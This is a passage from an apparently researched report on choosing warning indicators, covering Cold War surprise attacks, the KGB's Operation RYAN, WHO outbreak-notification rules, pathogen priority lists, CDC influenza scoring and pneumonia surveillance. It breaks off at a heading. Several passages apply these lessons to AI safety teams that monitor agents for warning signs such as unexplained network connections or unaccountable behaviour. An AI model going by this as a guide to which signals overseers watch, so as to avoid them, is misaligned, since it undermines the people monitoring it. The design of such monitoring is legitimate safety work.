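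In Czechoslovakia in 1968, unlike in Berlin, the Americans had plenty of good evidence. The Soviet Union openly objected to the reforms in Prague. It mobilised units and moved them to the border in early May, and in June it sent troops into the country for an exercise. It invaded on the night of 20 August. Until then, many analysts had believed that the Soviet Union valued good relations with the United States more than its control of Prague. There were so many reports that some of the most important apparently never reached senior officials. The invasion didn't threaten NATO, so the mistake did the United States little harm, and analysts used what they had seen to improve their lists of warning signs.

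In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel called up some of its reservists. No attack came, which seemed to confirm Israeli military intelligence's judgement that war was unlikely. It believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and it gave this one condition more weight than everything it could see at the front. When Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again in the autumn, Israel ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of the attack, 6 October. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, notes that Israeli leaders had received warnings but feared that mobilising would damage the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

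One uneventful build-up should not have reassured them much. If someone starts with no idea what share of such build-ups are real, and so considers every share from none to all equally likely, Bayes' rule still gives a one-in-three chance that the next is real after one build-up comes to nothing.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, anyone could see troops gathering near the border in satellite photographs. The list of warning signs that American analysts used is not public. The analysts concluded that Russia could invade and that President Putin would decide at the last minute, and they described what later happened in unusual detail. The Biden administration accepted the warning and shared it with its allies. As Ikani recounts, France and Germany remained unconvinced. They remembered the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul a few months before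 had surprised the Americans themselves. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

### Why "success" and "failure" are too coarse

American intelligence on Ukraine succeeded in Washington but failed in Berlin, although both governments heard much the same warning. Ikani therefore grades three parts of a warning separately: whether analysts understood the threat correctly and in time (the analytical part), whether the warning got through the organisation to the people who could act (the process part), and whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do (the political part). Each part can be a full success, a near success, a mixed result, a significant failure or a complete failure.

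On this scale, a warning can fully succeed even if the disaster still happens. Ikani gives the example of Washington's handling of the Ukraine warning. Decision-makers received it early, believed it, understood it and considered their options. She also says that improving one part can damage another. An analyst who simplifies a finding to persuade a minister may make it less accurate, and a faster process leaves less time for analysis.

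The scheme has no separate category for choosing signs, which comes before the analysis. The table adds one and roughly sorts the six cases.

| Case | Choice of signs | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Adequate | Correct by mid-November, but underestimated the size of the force | Warning issued; unclear who read it | No change of plan |
| Berlin, 1961 | Too little to tell one kind of closure from the other | Expected the wrong border to close | No correct warning to pass on | Surprise |
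| Cuba, 1962 | Adequate in each region, with little to connect them | Slow until the missiles were found | Two groups worked apart | Effective once informed |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Adequate | Many analysts ruled out an invasion | Key reports stayed with analysts | Little needed |
| Israel, 1973 | Too much weight on one condition | War judged unlikely | Warnings reached leaders | Mobilised too late |
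| Ukraine, 2022 | Apparently adequate | Accurate | Reached Washington and its allies | Accepted in Washington, doubted in Paris and Berlin |

Berlin and Israel are the clearest failures to choose the right signs, though even in Israel's case the troops were visible. In the other cases, people mostly had the right signs but misread them, failed to pass them on or didn't act. A better list of signs would not have changed MacArthur's plans in November 1950, for example. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, a short guide from 1987, likewise blames most failures on mistaken beliefs and poor analysis, and fewer on a lack of information.

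The choice of signs matters much more when the preparations are small or unfamiliar, as they were in Berlin, than when the danger is a large invasion. An army of several hundred thousand men is hard to overlook, and soldiers have known for centuries what it must do before it attacks. AI researchers who have modelled indicators on this tradition are dealing with failures whose early signs are small or unfamiliar.

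### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began an operation to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. It called the operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in 1982, announced the operation in speeches since published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute at George Washington University. He told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Officers who take such an order literally will try to maximise sensitivity and will have little reason to worry about false alarms.

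In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office 20 tasks. Officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter, watch the people who would take the nuclear decision, check how much blood the blood banks held, and monitor church leaders and bankers. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the much larger catalogue that followed in 1984–85. It held 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park, under five headings: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. By 1986 the Stasi, the East German security service, reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators, or 77%, "though to varying degree".

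Some of these signs were good choices. Movements at missile depots might well have revealed a real attack, and the KGB's watchers had correctly identified the aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war. Other signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, came from imagining how the Soviet side itself would prepare. Grabo's method requires analysts to study the adversary's habits, but the KGB drew partly on Soviet habits and perhaps on the German invasion of 1941, when an attacker still needed months to gather an army.

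Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many would amount to a warning. This matters because, on a list this long, some indicators are likely to appear even when nothing is wrong. If each of the 226 covered indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 11 would appear each month. If they were also independent, a month with none would come about once in 9,000 years.

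### A list with only one explanation

The more serious fault was that the KGB built the catalogue around a single feared event. For each sign, its officers asked whether they would expect to see it before a nuclear attack. To judge how well the sign distinguished an attack from other explanations, they also needed to ask how often they would see it if NATO were holding an exercise, preparing to defend itself, or doing nothing unusual.

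NATO's exercises show the difference. Every autumn NATO flew thousands of troops to Europe for a series of exercises that ended with Able Archer, in which its headquarters practised nuclear launch procedures. The catalogue included large troop flights, protective clothing against chemical weapons and changes in military communications. All of these would appear before an attack, but most also appeared in an ordinary exercise. Suppose there is an exercise every year, a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a real attack, and no difference between the signs of each. Anyone who sees the signs should still put the chance of an attack at about one in 1,000. Someone who considers only whether the signs fit an attack will become more worried with each one.

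Evidence for a peaceful explanation didn't help, because the KGB could reinterpret it. Well-placed KGB and Stasi agents at NATO headquarters supplied details of a system for giving early warning of an attack by the Soviet side. This suggested that NATO was afraid of being attacked, but the two services decided that NATO could also use the system to prepare an attack of its own.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described the result as a "vicious circle". Headquarters required its officers abroad to report alarming signs, even if they didn't believe in them. It then took the reports as confirmation and asked for more, and the extra effort produced more reports without anyone needing to lie. Because the number of reports rose with the number of people looking, the increase was not by itself evidence of what NATO was doing. From 1984 the KGB set aside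 300 posts for the work.

Some of the people involved saw the danger. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence spoke of the need not to be deceived by the indicators, and Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether a development was really a crisis. His minister, Erich Mielke, repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war might start, such as a crisis in central Europe that got out of hand, but the KGB ignored him. The list might therefore also have missed a war that began in one of those ways. Monthly reports on signs of a sudden nuclear attack continued until April 1989, when the Cold War was almost over.

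If the officers had also considered the rival hypothesis of an exercise, they might have listed signs that point away from an attack, such as troops going home on schedule or leaders keeping to their travel plans. These signs are easy to observe and can lower the estimated chance of an attack, while a catalogue without them can only raise it.

The harm a false alarm could do should also have made the KGB more careful. Its instructions referred to gaining time for "retaliatory measures", which the historian Benjamin Fischer, one of the contributors to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, takes to mean striking first. Suppose a first strike was the only response, that it would have prevented all the harm from a real attack, and that striking by mistake would have been as bad as being attacked. If the cost of watching is negligible, the break-even probability from the previous section becomes f / (s +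 f). With a sensitivity (s) of 90% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5%, acting on the list is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in the period is already above one in 19. For most signals, a huge possible loss is a reason to act on weak evidence, but that reasoning fails here because the response could cause the same loss.

### How dangerous was the 1983 war scare?

Many historians have written that RYAN and the Able Archer exercise nearly caused a nuclear war in November 1983. On this account, Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Others think this never happened.

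The National Security Archive argues that the fear was real and that senior Soviet leaders shared it. Soon after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said publicly that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. A general who served in the Soviet missile forces recalled that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet units had moved nuclear weapons to the forces that would deliver them. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, but argues that the tension made war by miscalculation more likely.

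In *A Cold War Conundrum*, an earlier study for the CIA, Fischer also concluded that the fear was genuine. He pointed out that the United States had deliberately unsettled the Soviet Union from early 1981. US bombers flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute, and US warships slipped past Soviet surveillance. If he was right, some of what alarmed Moscow was real, and a better list of warning signs would also have picked it up.

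Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and, as a research and development project, could hardly have set off a crisis. Soviet-bloc observers knew the exercise from earlier years and watched it calmly. East German records support him on one point, since the Stasi began collecting systematically for RYAN only in 1985. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles persuasive and cautions that a 1990 report by an American presidential advisory board, which helped establish the story of a near miss, was written without access to Soviet archives. Its writers admitted that the depth of Soviet concern during the exercise was "difficult to gauge".

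The two sides sometimes read the same words differently. In July 1981 Andropov told Mielke that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong. The National Security Archive finds this ominous, while Miles takes it as evidence that Andropov thought the Americans understood the risks. Fischer has moved partly towards the sceptics. In *Forecasting Nuclear War* he admits that he and others had been mesmerised by the stark tone of the KGB's telegrams, and he describes Soviet leaders as nervous but not terrified.

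The sceptics seem to have the better case on whether Soviet leaders came close to launching. No document shows that the leaders did, and RYAN was too undeveloped in 1983 to have pushed them there. It's harder to say how much the operation added to their general fear. Historians have not found its monthly reports from 1983, and the evidence for Gordievsky's circle comes largely from his own account. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered RYAN as window dressing, a stream of reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The documents clearly show the catalogue's faults, but they don't establish how those faults affected Soviet decisions.

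An incident six weeks before Able Archer suggests why a bad list of warning signs may do less harm than expected. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Torigian notes that details remain disputed, but the Soviet side may have doubted its warning system because it thought an American attack politically unlikely. If so, a sensible view of the base rate kept a faulty signal from doing harm. Ten years earlier, the same kind of confidence had led people in Israel to dismiss a real warning.

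### The cases nobody studies

These cases don't show how often an indicator works. To estimate its sensitivity, the share of attacks it flags, researchers would need a record of every attack, including those the service saw coming. They would also need a record of every alarm that no attack followed to estimate how often its alarms are right. But historians mostly study disasters. Grabo remarks in her 1987 guide that a "non-event attracts no attention", and Ikani adds that successes often stay classified.

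Analysts' doubts about a warning sign can look less reasonable after an attack than they were at the time. Suppose a country watched 20 large military build-ups, and five ended in an attack. A historian who studies only the five attacks will find a build-up before each one and may wonder how anyone missed it. But the analysts also saw 15 build-ups that led to nothing, so acting on every build-up would have meant three false alarms for each real attack.

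Some of the 15 may not have been false alarms. The other side may have been bluffing, or changed its mind, or called off a real attack because its target was ready. If five attacks were called off for that reason, ten of the 20 alarms were right, not five. The Cuban crisis is an example from the Soviet side. Grabo believes the United States would have attacked the missile sites. A Soviet analyst who predicted this would have been right, but the Soviets removed the missiles and no attack came, so the prediction would look like a false alarm in any count.

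The same gap makes it hard to test Grabo's own conclusions. She reports that a minority of experienced analysts has often made the most accurate judgements in crises, and that those using her method forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. She was there and may well be right, but testing her conclusions would require counting how often similar minorities predicted attacks that never came.

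Counting all of a service's correct judgements would be a poor way to measure how well it warns of attacks. Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so a service that received no information and reported every day that all was well would usually be right, but it would miss every attack.

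## How do health authorities decide which outbreaks and pathogens to watch?

Outbreaks happen often enough for researchers to do some of the counting that historians of surprise attacks cannot. Health officials decide whether to alert other countries when something unusual happens, and experts decide in advance which pathogens deserve vaccines, tests and research money. Both groups rely largely on structured judgement, and researchers have measured how accurate the officials' decisions are.

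### Four questions about an event

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. A country must now notify WHO of any event that may become an international public health emergency. Officials use a procedure in Annex 2 to decide which events qualify.

They first check for four diseases. Under the current text from WHO, a country must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event that might matter internationally, officials answer four yes-or-no questions:

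1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Each question has two to four sub-questions, and a yes to any of them makes the answer to the main question yes. For example, the impact is serious if the number of cases is high for that place and time, if the event could have a high impact later, or if the country needs outside help. A country that answers yes to any two of the four main questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

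A copy of the text from the Council of the EU includes a second list of diseases, among them cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. Officials must always assess these diseases using the four questions, but they need not report every case. The copy also marks the 2024 amendments. The procedure already covered events of unknown cause, and the new wording specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an "unknown or novel cause", which is how Covid-19 first appeared. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected them, in most cases because their parliaments had to approve them first.

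### How accurate are the answers?

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the four questions on 175 events. They took the events from a published list of new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections between 1940 and 2004, starting with the most recent. One investigator answered the questions for each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who had not seen those answers then judged with hindsight whether the event had been of international concern.

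| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify WHO | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Do not notify | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The procedure caught 44 of the 46 serious events, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Its specificity was only 38%. Edelstein and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 35.8%, although 44 of the 124 events it flagged is 35.5%.

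The predictive value reached 35.8% only because serious events were common in the sample. The diagnosticity is the sensitivity of 95.6% divided by the false-alarm rate of 62%, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an event is serious by only about 1.54. A predictive value of 35.8% means odds of 0.56 to 1 after an alarm. Dividing by 1.54 gives odds of 0.36 to 1 before it, a base rate of about 27%. This agrees with the direct count of 46 serious events in 175, or 26.3%.

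If 1% of events were serious and the error rates stayed the same, the predictive value would fall to about 1.5%. But the error rates might differ, because all 175 events were notable enough to enter a scientific database, and officials would probably find it easier to dismiss an ordinary outbreak of food poisoning. Edelstein and colleagues also expect officials to discard the least worrying events before asking the four questions, which would raise the share of alarms that are real.

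The procedure is much better at ruling out serious events. Only 2 of the 51 events it cleared were serious, so a decision not to notify lowers the chance that an event is serious from about 26% to 4%. A country could reasonably use the questions to decide which events to set aside, as long as somebody looks more closely at the rest.

Most of the false alarms probably come from the first two questions, about seriousness and unusualness. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgement only 49.7% of the time on seriousness and 58.3% on unusualness, compared with 81.1% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. Under the two-of-four rule, an event that looks serious and unusual is notifiable even if nobody expects it to cross a border. Edelstein and colleagues suggest defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if reports become too numerous, but they also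 see a benefit in keeping the definitions loose, because nobody knows what the next threat will look like.

The test's high sensitivity can be misleading because the experts decided which events were truly of concern by rating four statements taken from the same four questions, such as whether the event had in fact spread internationally. The study therefore measures how well officials could answer the questions early, but provides much less evidence about whether these were the right questions. Its list of events also over-represents rich countries, with 77 events from the Americas and only eight from WHO's African region.

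### Why accept so many false alarms?

Edelstein and colleagues accept the low specificity as long as the number of reports stays low enough for WHO to examine them, because a missed emergency would do far more harm than an unnecessary report.

Suppose an unnecessary report costs $1 million, early notice of a serious event saves $10 billion, and answering the questions costs almost nothing. By the break-even formula, using the procedure is then better than reporting nothing if more than about 1 event in 15,000 is serious. If more than about 1 in 1,150 is serious, reporting every event is better still, because the procedure misses 4% of the serious ones. On those assumptions, the main reason to filter events like the ones in the study is that WHO can't investigate them all.

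A country may see the costs differently, because reporting an outbreak could lose it far more than $1 million in tourism and trade, while much of the benefit of early notice goes to its neighbours. The fourth question makes this conflict worse, since a likely trade restriction is a ground for reporting an event but also gives the country a reason to hide it.

### Do countries use the procedure?

The evidence on how often countries use Annex 2 is mixed. Edelstein and colleagues quote an assessment that found "little evidence" of frequent or routine use. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed the national offices responsible for reporting to WHO. The survey ran in late 2009 and early 2010, and 133 of 193 countries replied. Their answers were much more positive, with 77% saying they always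 or usually used Annex 2 to assess possible emergencies and 95% finding it always or usually useful.

Both accounts may be right. In interviews, some offices told Anema and colleagues that they applied the questions to every event in their national surveillance system, while others applied them only when they already suspected that an event was notifiable. An office that used the procedure only for suspected events could truthfully answer "always" even if it had used it just twice in a year. Officials also have a reason to tell researchers working for WHO that they follow WHO's rules.

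*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) received responses from 121 of 196 countries in the last months before Covid-19. About 13% of them had never notified WHO of a possible emergency. A small country may have had nothing to report, but over more than a decade, the lack of notifications could also mean that officials missed events or chose not to report them. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that all but one country in the Western Pacific had made a notification by January 2017.

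Packer and colleagues also asked officials what affects how quickly countries report. More than half mentioned concern about what WHO would do with the information, 41% mentioned a lack of authority to notify, 40% damage to their country's image, and 33% harm to tourism or trade. More than a third needed clearance from other ministries. The 95.6% figure does not account for these delays, because the investigator in the validity study did not have to seek government approval.

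### Ranking diseases before an outbreak

WHO's priority disease list directs research towards diseases that could cause an international emergency and for which there are few or no vaccines, treatments or tests. The list grew out of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which came as a surprise. *Consequences of Pathogen Lists* recounts that in 2013 the world was watching MERS, a coronavirus, and H7N9, a strain of bird flu.

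At a first meeting in December 2015, participants chose six known diseases or groups of diseases, plus an entry for "a new disease". They put Zika in a second tier, according to *Emerging and Neglected Infectious Diseases*.

*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the more formal method WHO used for the 2017 revision. A committee of 24 experts began with 18 diseases. They agreed to reassess the eight from the earlier list and used a two-step Delphi process to choose among the other ten, scoring each from 0 to 1,000 for how well it fitted the list's purpose. They selected five of the ten, which left 13 diseases in total.

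The experts then compared the 13 diseases on criteria such as how easily each spreads between people and how much it could disrupt society. They used relative scores because there was no agreed absolute scale for such poorly understood diseases. Scoring two diseases at 3 and 5 had the same effect as scoring them at 7 and 9. A different group of experts had already set the weight of each criterion, so nobody could adjust the weights to favour a particular disease after seeing the scores. WHO combined the experts' comparisons into a single score for each disease.

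Six diseases came out clearly on top. The scores of the others overlapped too much to separate them, so the committee settled the rest with another Delphi round. The final list had nine entries:

- Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever
- Ebola and Marburg
- Lassa and related fevers
- MERS
- other dangerous coronaviruses, such as SARS
- Nipah and related viruses
- Rift Valley fever
- severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (a tick-borne disease)
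- Zika

Si Mehand and colleagues call these ten diseases, which works if Ebola and Marburg count separately.

WHO tested whether the ranking depended on the weights. With equal weights, only two diseases swapped places. Raising each weight by 20% made no notable difference, and doubling the heaviest weights or dropping those criteria changed the scores much more than the order. A separate tool that used absolute scores sorted the diseases into the same three tiers. Although the lack of vaccines and treatments was half the reason for having a list, that criterion had almost no effect, perhaps because nearly all the candidates lacked them.

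These checks give good reason to think that debating exact weights would have wasted the committee's time. But they can't reveal an error that all the experts shared, or a disease left off the original list of 18. Si Mehand and colleagues contrast this short list with a North American exercise that screened more than 3,000 organisms. They also note that the diseases with the strongest support had all caused major outbreaks recently. Zika had moved up from the second tier after its epidemic in the Americas. The rankings may therefore partly reflect how well committee members remembered each disease.

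### Did the list anticipate Covid-19?

The 2018 list included "Disease X", which stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. The 2015 list had a similar entry, "a new disease". Covid-19 began at the end of 2019.

The list included the right type of virus. Dangerous coronaviruses had been on it from the start, and the virus that causes Covid-19 is a close relative of the SARS virus. The 2017 wording, "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", was broad enough to cover Covid-19. The Disease X entry was also correct, but that is less impressive because an entry for any unknown disease can hardly be wrong.

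The list was less useful for deciding exactly what to prepare. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* names the five viruses that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemics, had chosen as its main targets: Lassa, MERS, Nipah, Rift Valley fever and chikungunya. The SARS virus was not among them, and chikungunya was not on WHO's 2018 list. The coalition also funded general methods for making vaccines quickly, with Disease X in mind. A funder that knew only that an unfamiliar virus was coming would have had good reason to choose the general methods. It's hard to tell how much the list sped up Covid-19 vaccines, because nobody can observe how the work would have gone without it.

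Apart from Covid-19, there are few cases to judge WHO's list by. Six of the ten listed diseases caused outbreaks in 2018, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the experts chose diseases that had caused outbreaks before. Mpox is a clearer miss, since it was on neither the 2017 list nor the 2018 one, and WHO supported research on it only after it had spread. WHO had also planned to review the list every year, but Health Policy Watch's *WHO consults scientists over pathogens with pandemic potential* reported that the 2018 version was still the latest when work on the next revision was under way.

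That revision, WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), was much larger. More than 200 scientists considered 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. They again used the Delphi method, followed by at least one meeting for each group. The new list names more than 30 priority pathogens. It also names "prototype" pathogens, which researchers can study to learn about a whole family. WHO recommends some research on every family, even those that seem harmless.

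WHO says it made this change because experts tend to choose pathogens they already have data on, and they have the least data on places with many animal species and few laboratories.

The 2024 list names two types of ebolavirus, Zaire and Sudan, but WHO (2026) describes a rapidly evolving epidemic of another type, Bundibugyo, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The experts had again chosen the right virus family but not the right virus within it. The outbreak would have counted as a success for the 2017 list, which simply said "filoviral diseases". A broad entry is more likely to be right, but it is less useful to a laboratory deciding which vaccine to make.

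### Scoring influenza viruses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a more detailed method for a narrower problem. Many influenza viruses circulate in animals and occasionally infect people, and the agency can't prepare a vaccine against each one. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes the agency's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which combines expert scores to answer two questions: how likely a virus is to start spreading steadily between people (emergence), and how much harm it would do if it did (impact).

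Experts score each flu virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. Four concern the virus itself: its genetic variation, which cells it binds to, how well it spreads between laboratory animals and whether drugs work against it. Three concern people: how many are already immune, how severe the illness is and whether existing vaccines match the virus. The last three are the number of human infections, the range of animals infected and how widely the virus has spread among them. Written definitions tie the scores to evidence. For example, a virus scores 8 or more on the drug element only if it resists at least one drug in the main class of flu drugs.

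The weights come from a ranking. Experts find it hard to say that one element matters 1.5 times as much as another, so CDC asked 29 of them only how important each element was and put the ten in order. A formula then turns each position into a weight. With K elements, the one in position k gets

weight = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K)

With ten elements, the first gets a weight of 0.293, the second 0.193 and the last 0.01. (Trock and colleagues print 0.001 for the last, but then the weights do not add up to one.) These weights are the average of all sets of weights consistent with the order. The top four elements account for about 74% of the total weight.

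On the question of emergence, 27 of the 29 experts rated human infections as most important, and the severity of the illness came close to last. Severity came first on the question of impact. CDC multiplies each element's average score by its weight and adds the results.

| Virus | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, 2004 strain | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| H1N1 from a wild duck | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| H3N2 variant from pigs, after 12 human cases | 6.5 | 5.4 |
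| H3N2 variant from pigs, after 321 human cases | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| H7N9 bird flu, April 2013 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| H7N9 bird flu, May 2013 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The pig virus scored lower after it had infected many more people, though a simple count of cases would have raised its score. By then researchers had found that many adults already had antibodies against it, and only one of the 309 people infected in 2012 had died.

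The rise in the H7N9 score shows that the scoring can treat missing evidence as evidence of low risk. In April nobody had tested whether the virus spread between laboratory animals, and the experts gave that element an average score of 1, the lowest possible. In May early results raised it to 7. If the experts had given the missing element a middle score of 5.5 in April, the emergence score would have been about 6.0 instead of 5.2, close to where it ended up a month later. A team that scores AI warning signs could easily make the same mistake by counting a model as having passed a test that nobody has run.

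Trock and colleagues want to use the tool to direct limited money towards the viruses that look most dangerous on current knowledge, for example when the government decides whether to stockpile a vaccine. They say they did not design it to predict the next pandemic virus, which they consider impossible for now. CDC can score only viruses that somebody has already found. The scores are not probabilities, and a virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3. Trock and colleagues worry that the decimal places may suggest "a sense of precision that is unfounded".

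### Bird flu and the pandemic of 2009

CDC built the tool after the 2009 flu pandemic showed why emergence and impact need separate scores. In the years before 2009, governments worried most about H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 and SARS prompted much of the work on international outbreak alerts, including the 2005 International Health Regulations, and China trained doctors to look for H5N1. But the 2009 pandemic came from a virus of swine origin, and health officials identified early cases in two children in southern California that spring. It was the first event that WHO declared an international emergency under the 2005 regulations.

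The new virus was an H1N1, a subtype that already circulated in people every year, so its name did not show that it was new. Some of the officials Anema and colleagues interviewed that winter found the Annex 2 entry for "a new subtype" difficult to apply.

The attention to bird flu was defensible. H5N1 causes very severe illness and has a higher impact score than the pig virus in the table, so a government that wants to prepare for the worst plausible pandemic could reasonably start with it. Some of the preparation, such as the new reporting rules, was useful against any virus. But it would have been wrong to assume that the most frightening virus was also the most likely to spread. The tool now gives the pig virus a higher emergence score than H5N1, mainly because the pig virus spread much better between laboratory animals.

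That is not evidence that the tool would have worked before 2009, since the experts chose and ranked the elements in 2011, when they already knew what had happened. WHO's 2024 list also reflects the lesson, as it names seven groups of influenza viruses, including H1.

### Watching for anything unusual

The priority list and the influenza tool both start from named threats. Laboratories can develop a test for a named virus, doctors can learn its symptoms, and a positive result is usually informative, but nobody is looking for a virus that is not on the list. The alternative is to watch for anything unusual, as the four questions in Annex 2 allow. This can in principle catch a threat that no expert has imagined, but it produces many more false alarms, and doctors have to recognise an event without knowing exactly what they are looking for.

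After SARS, China set up a system in 2004 to monitor pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals were to report any patient with unexplained pneumonia who had a fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a low or normal white blood cell count (or few lymphocytes), and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. The system helped find human infections with several new types of bird flu.

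Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, measured how well China's surveillance system for pneumonia of unknown etiology worked in two hospitals in Anhui province. For three months in 2016, trained officers checked the records of all 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections. They found that 335 (13%) met the system's case definition, but the hospitals had reported none of them. When the officers asked the doctors why, the most common reasons were that they had never heard of the system (76% of interviews) and did not understand the definition (53%). National training on the system had stopped in 2008. At one hospital, no doctor knew of the system. At the other, which had treated bird flu, all the doctors with more than ten years' experience knew of it, but only 23% of those with less than five years' experience did.

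Better training alone would produce too many reports. The definition was too broad for anyone to follow fully, and the system stayed manageable because doctors did not know it. China has more than 20,000 hospitals, and Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. During the H7N9 outbreak in 2013, the health authorities let doctors report directly, without approval from an expert committee, and received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, so the authorities brought the committee back.

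China's follow-up was also much narrower than its open-ended definition, because in practice it looked only for named diseases. The officers sent samples from 311 of the patients for influenza tests. Eighteen had seasonal flu and none had bird flu. The protocol called for SARS or MERS tests only if patients formed a cluster or had a relevant travel history, and none qualified. That left 293 people with unexplained pneumonia. One doctor did report a severe case to his supervisor, and the report reached the local health authority, but nobody passed it on to the national system after the influenza test came back negative. A patient with an entirely new virus would also have tested negative. According to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, reports before 2013 had risen above minimum levels only during known outbreaks of H5N1 and SARS, the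 only two diseases for which there was testing.

Evidence from Thailand suggests that under-reporting was not limited to two Chinese hospitals. *Enhanced surveillance for severe pneumonia, Thailand 2010–2015* compared hospital records with official reports and found that staff had reported 158 of 1,101 matching cases, or 14.4%. The share rose from 6.5% in 2011–12 to 18.1% in 2013–14, so such systems can improve. A system that reports one patient in seven could still detect a large outbreak, though probably not its first few cases.

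An AI safety team similarly has to divide its ten places between named signs and open-ended ones. An unexplained network connection is a named sign, while "any agent behaviour that an engineer can't account for" is open-ended. An open-ended sign is worth including only if the team can narrow it enough to handle the reports, and if somebody keeps investigating after the standard checks find nothing. Background information that is easy to collect can help narrow it. In Anhui, one patient in five told the officers about recent contact with animals, but only 6% of the medical records stated whether the patient had had any, so nobody could use the records to pick the cases most worth testing.

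Detecting threats quickly is also difficult. In October 2026, WHO (2026) set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. But under China's definition, a patient counts as a case only after antibiotics have failed for at least three days.

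## What has horizon scanning caught and missed?

Horizon scanners often start without a list of signs to look for, such as the symptoms that China's pneumonia system gave doctors. Conservation scientists have scanned for new threats and opportunities every year since 2009, and have checked how those on their first list turned out.

### Weak signals

The idea comes from business. From the early 1950s, some companies faced crises they had not foreseen, and commentators blamed their lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. Igor Ansoff, a mathematician who helped found the study of business strategy, pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) that most of the firms surprised by the 1970s oil crisis did have such systems. He compared their surprise to that of countries attacked without warning.

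Ansoff wanted managers to respond to weak signals, early and imprecise signs of an event that could matter a great deal. The information usually improves in stages. An airline might first sense that its fuel supply has become less secure, then learn that certain countries may restrict oil exports, then work out how much fuel it could lose, and only then know what to do about it. If it waits for the last stage before acting, it may have no time left to prepare.

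Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, note that the concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, define a signal's weakness as its distance from what the observer already knows, so a laboratory result could be a weak signal to a software engineer and an obvious danger to a virologist. A weak signal is not yet an indicator, because nobody has named it in advance.

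### Two kinds of scanning

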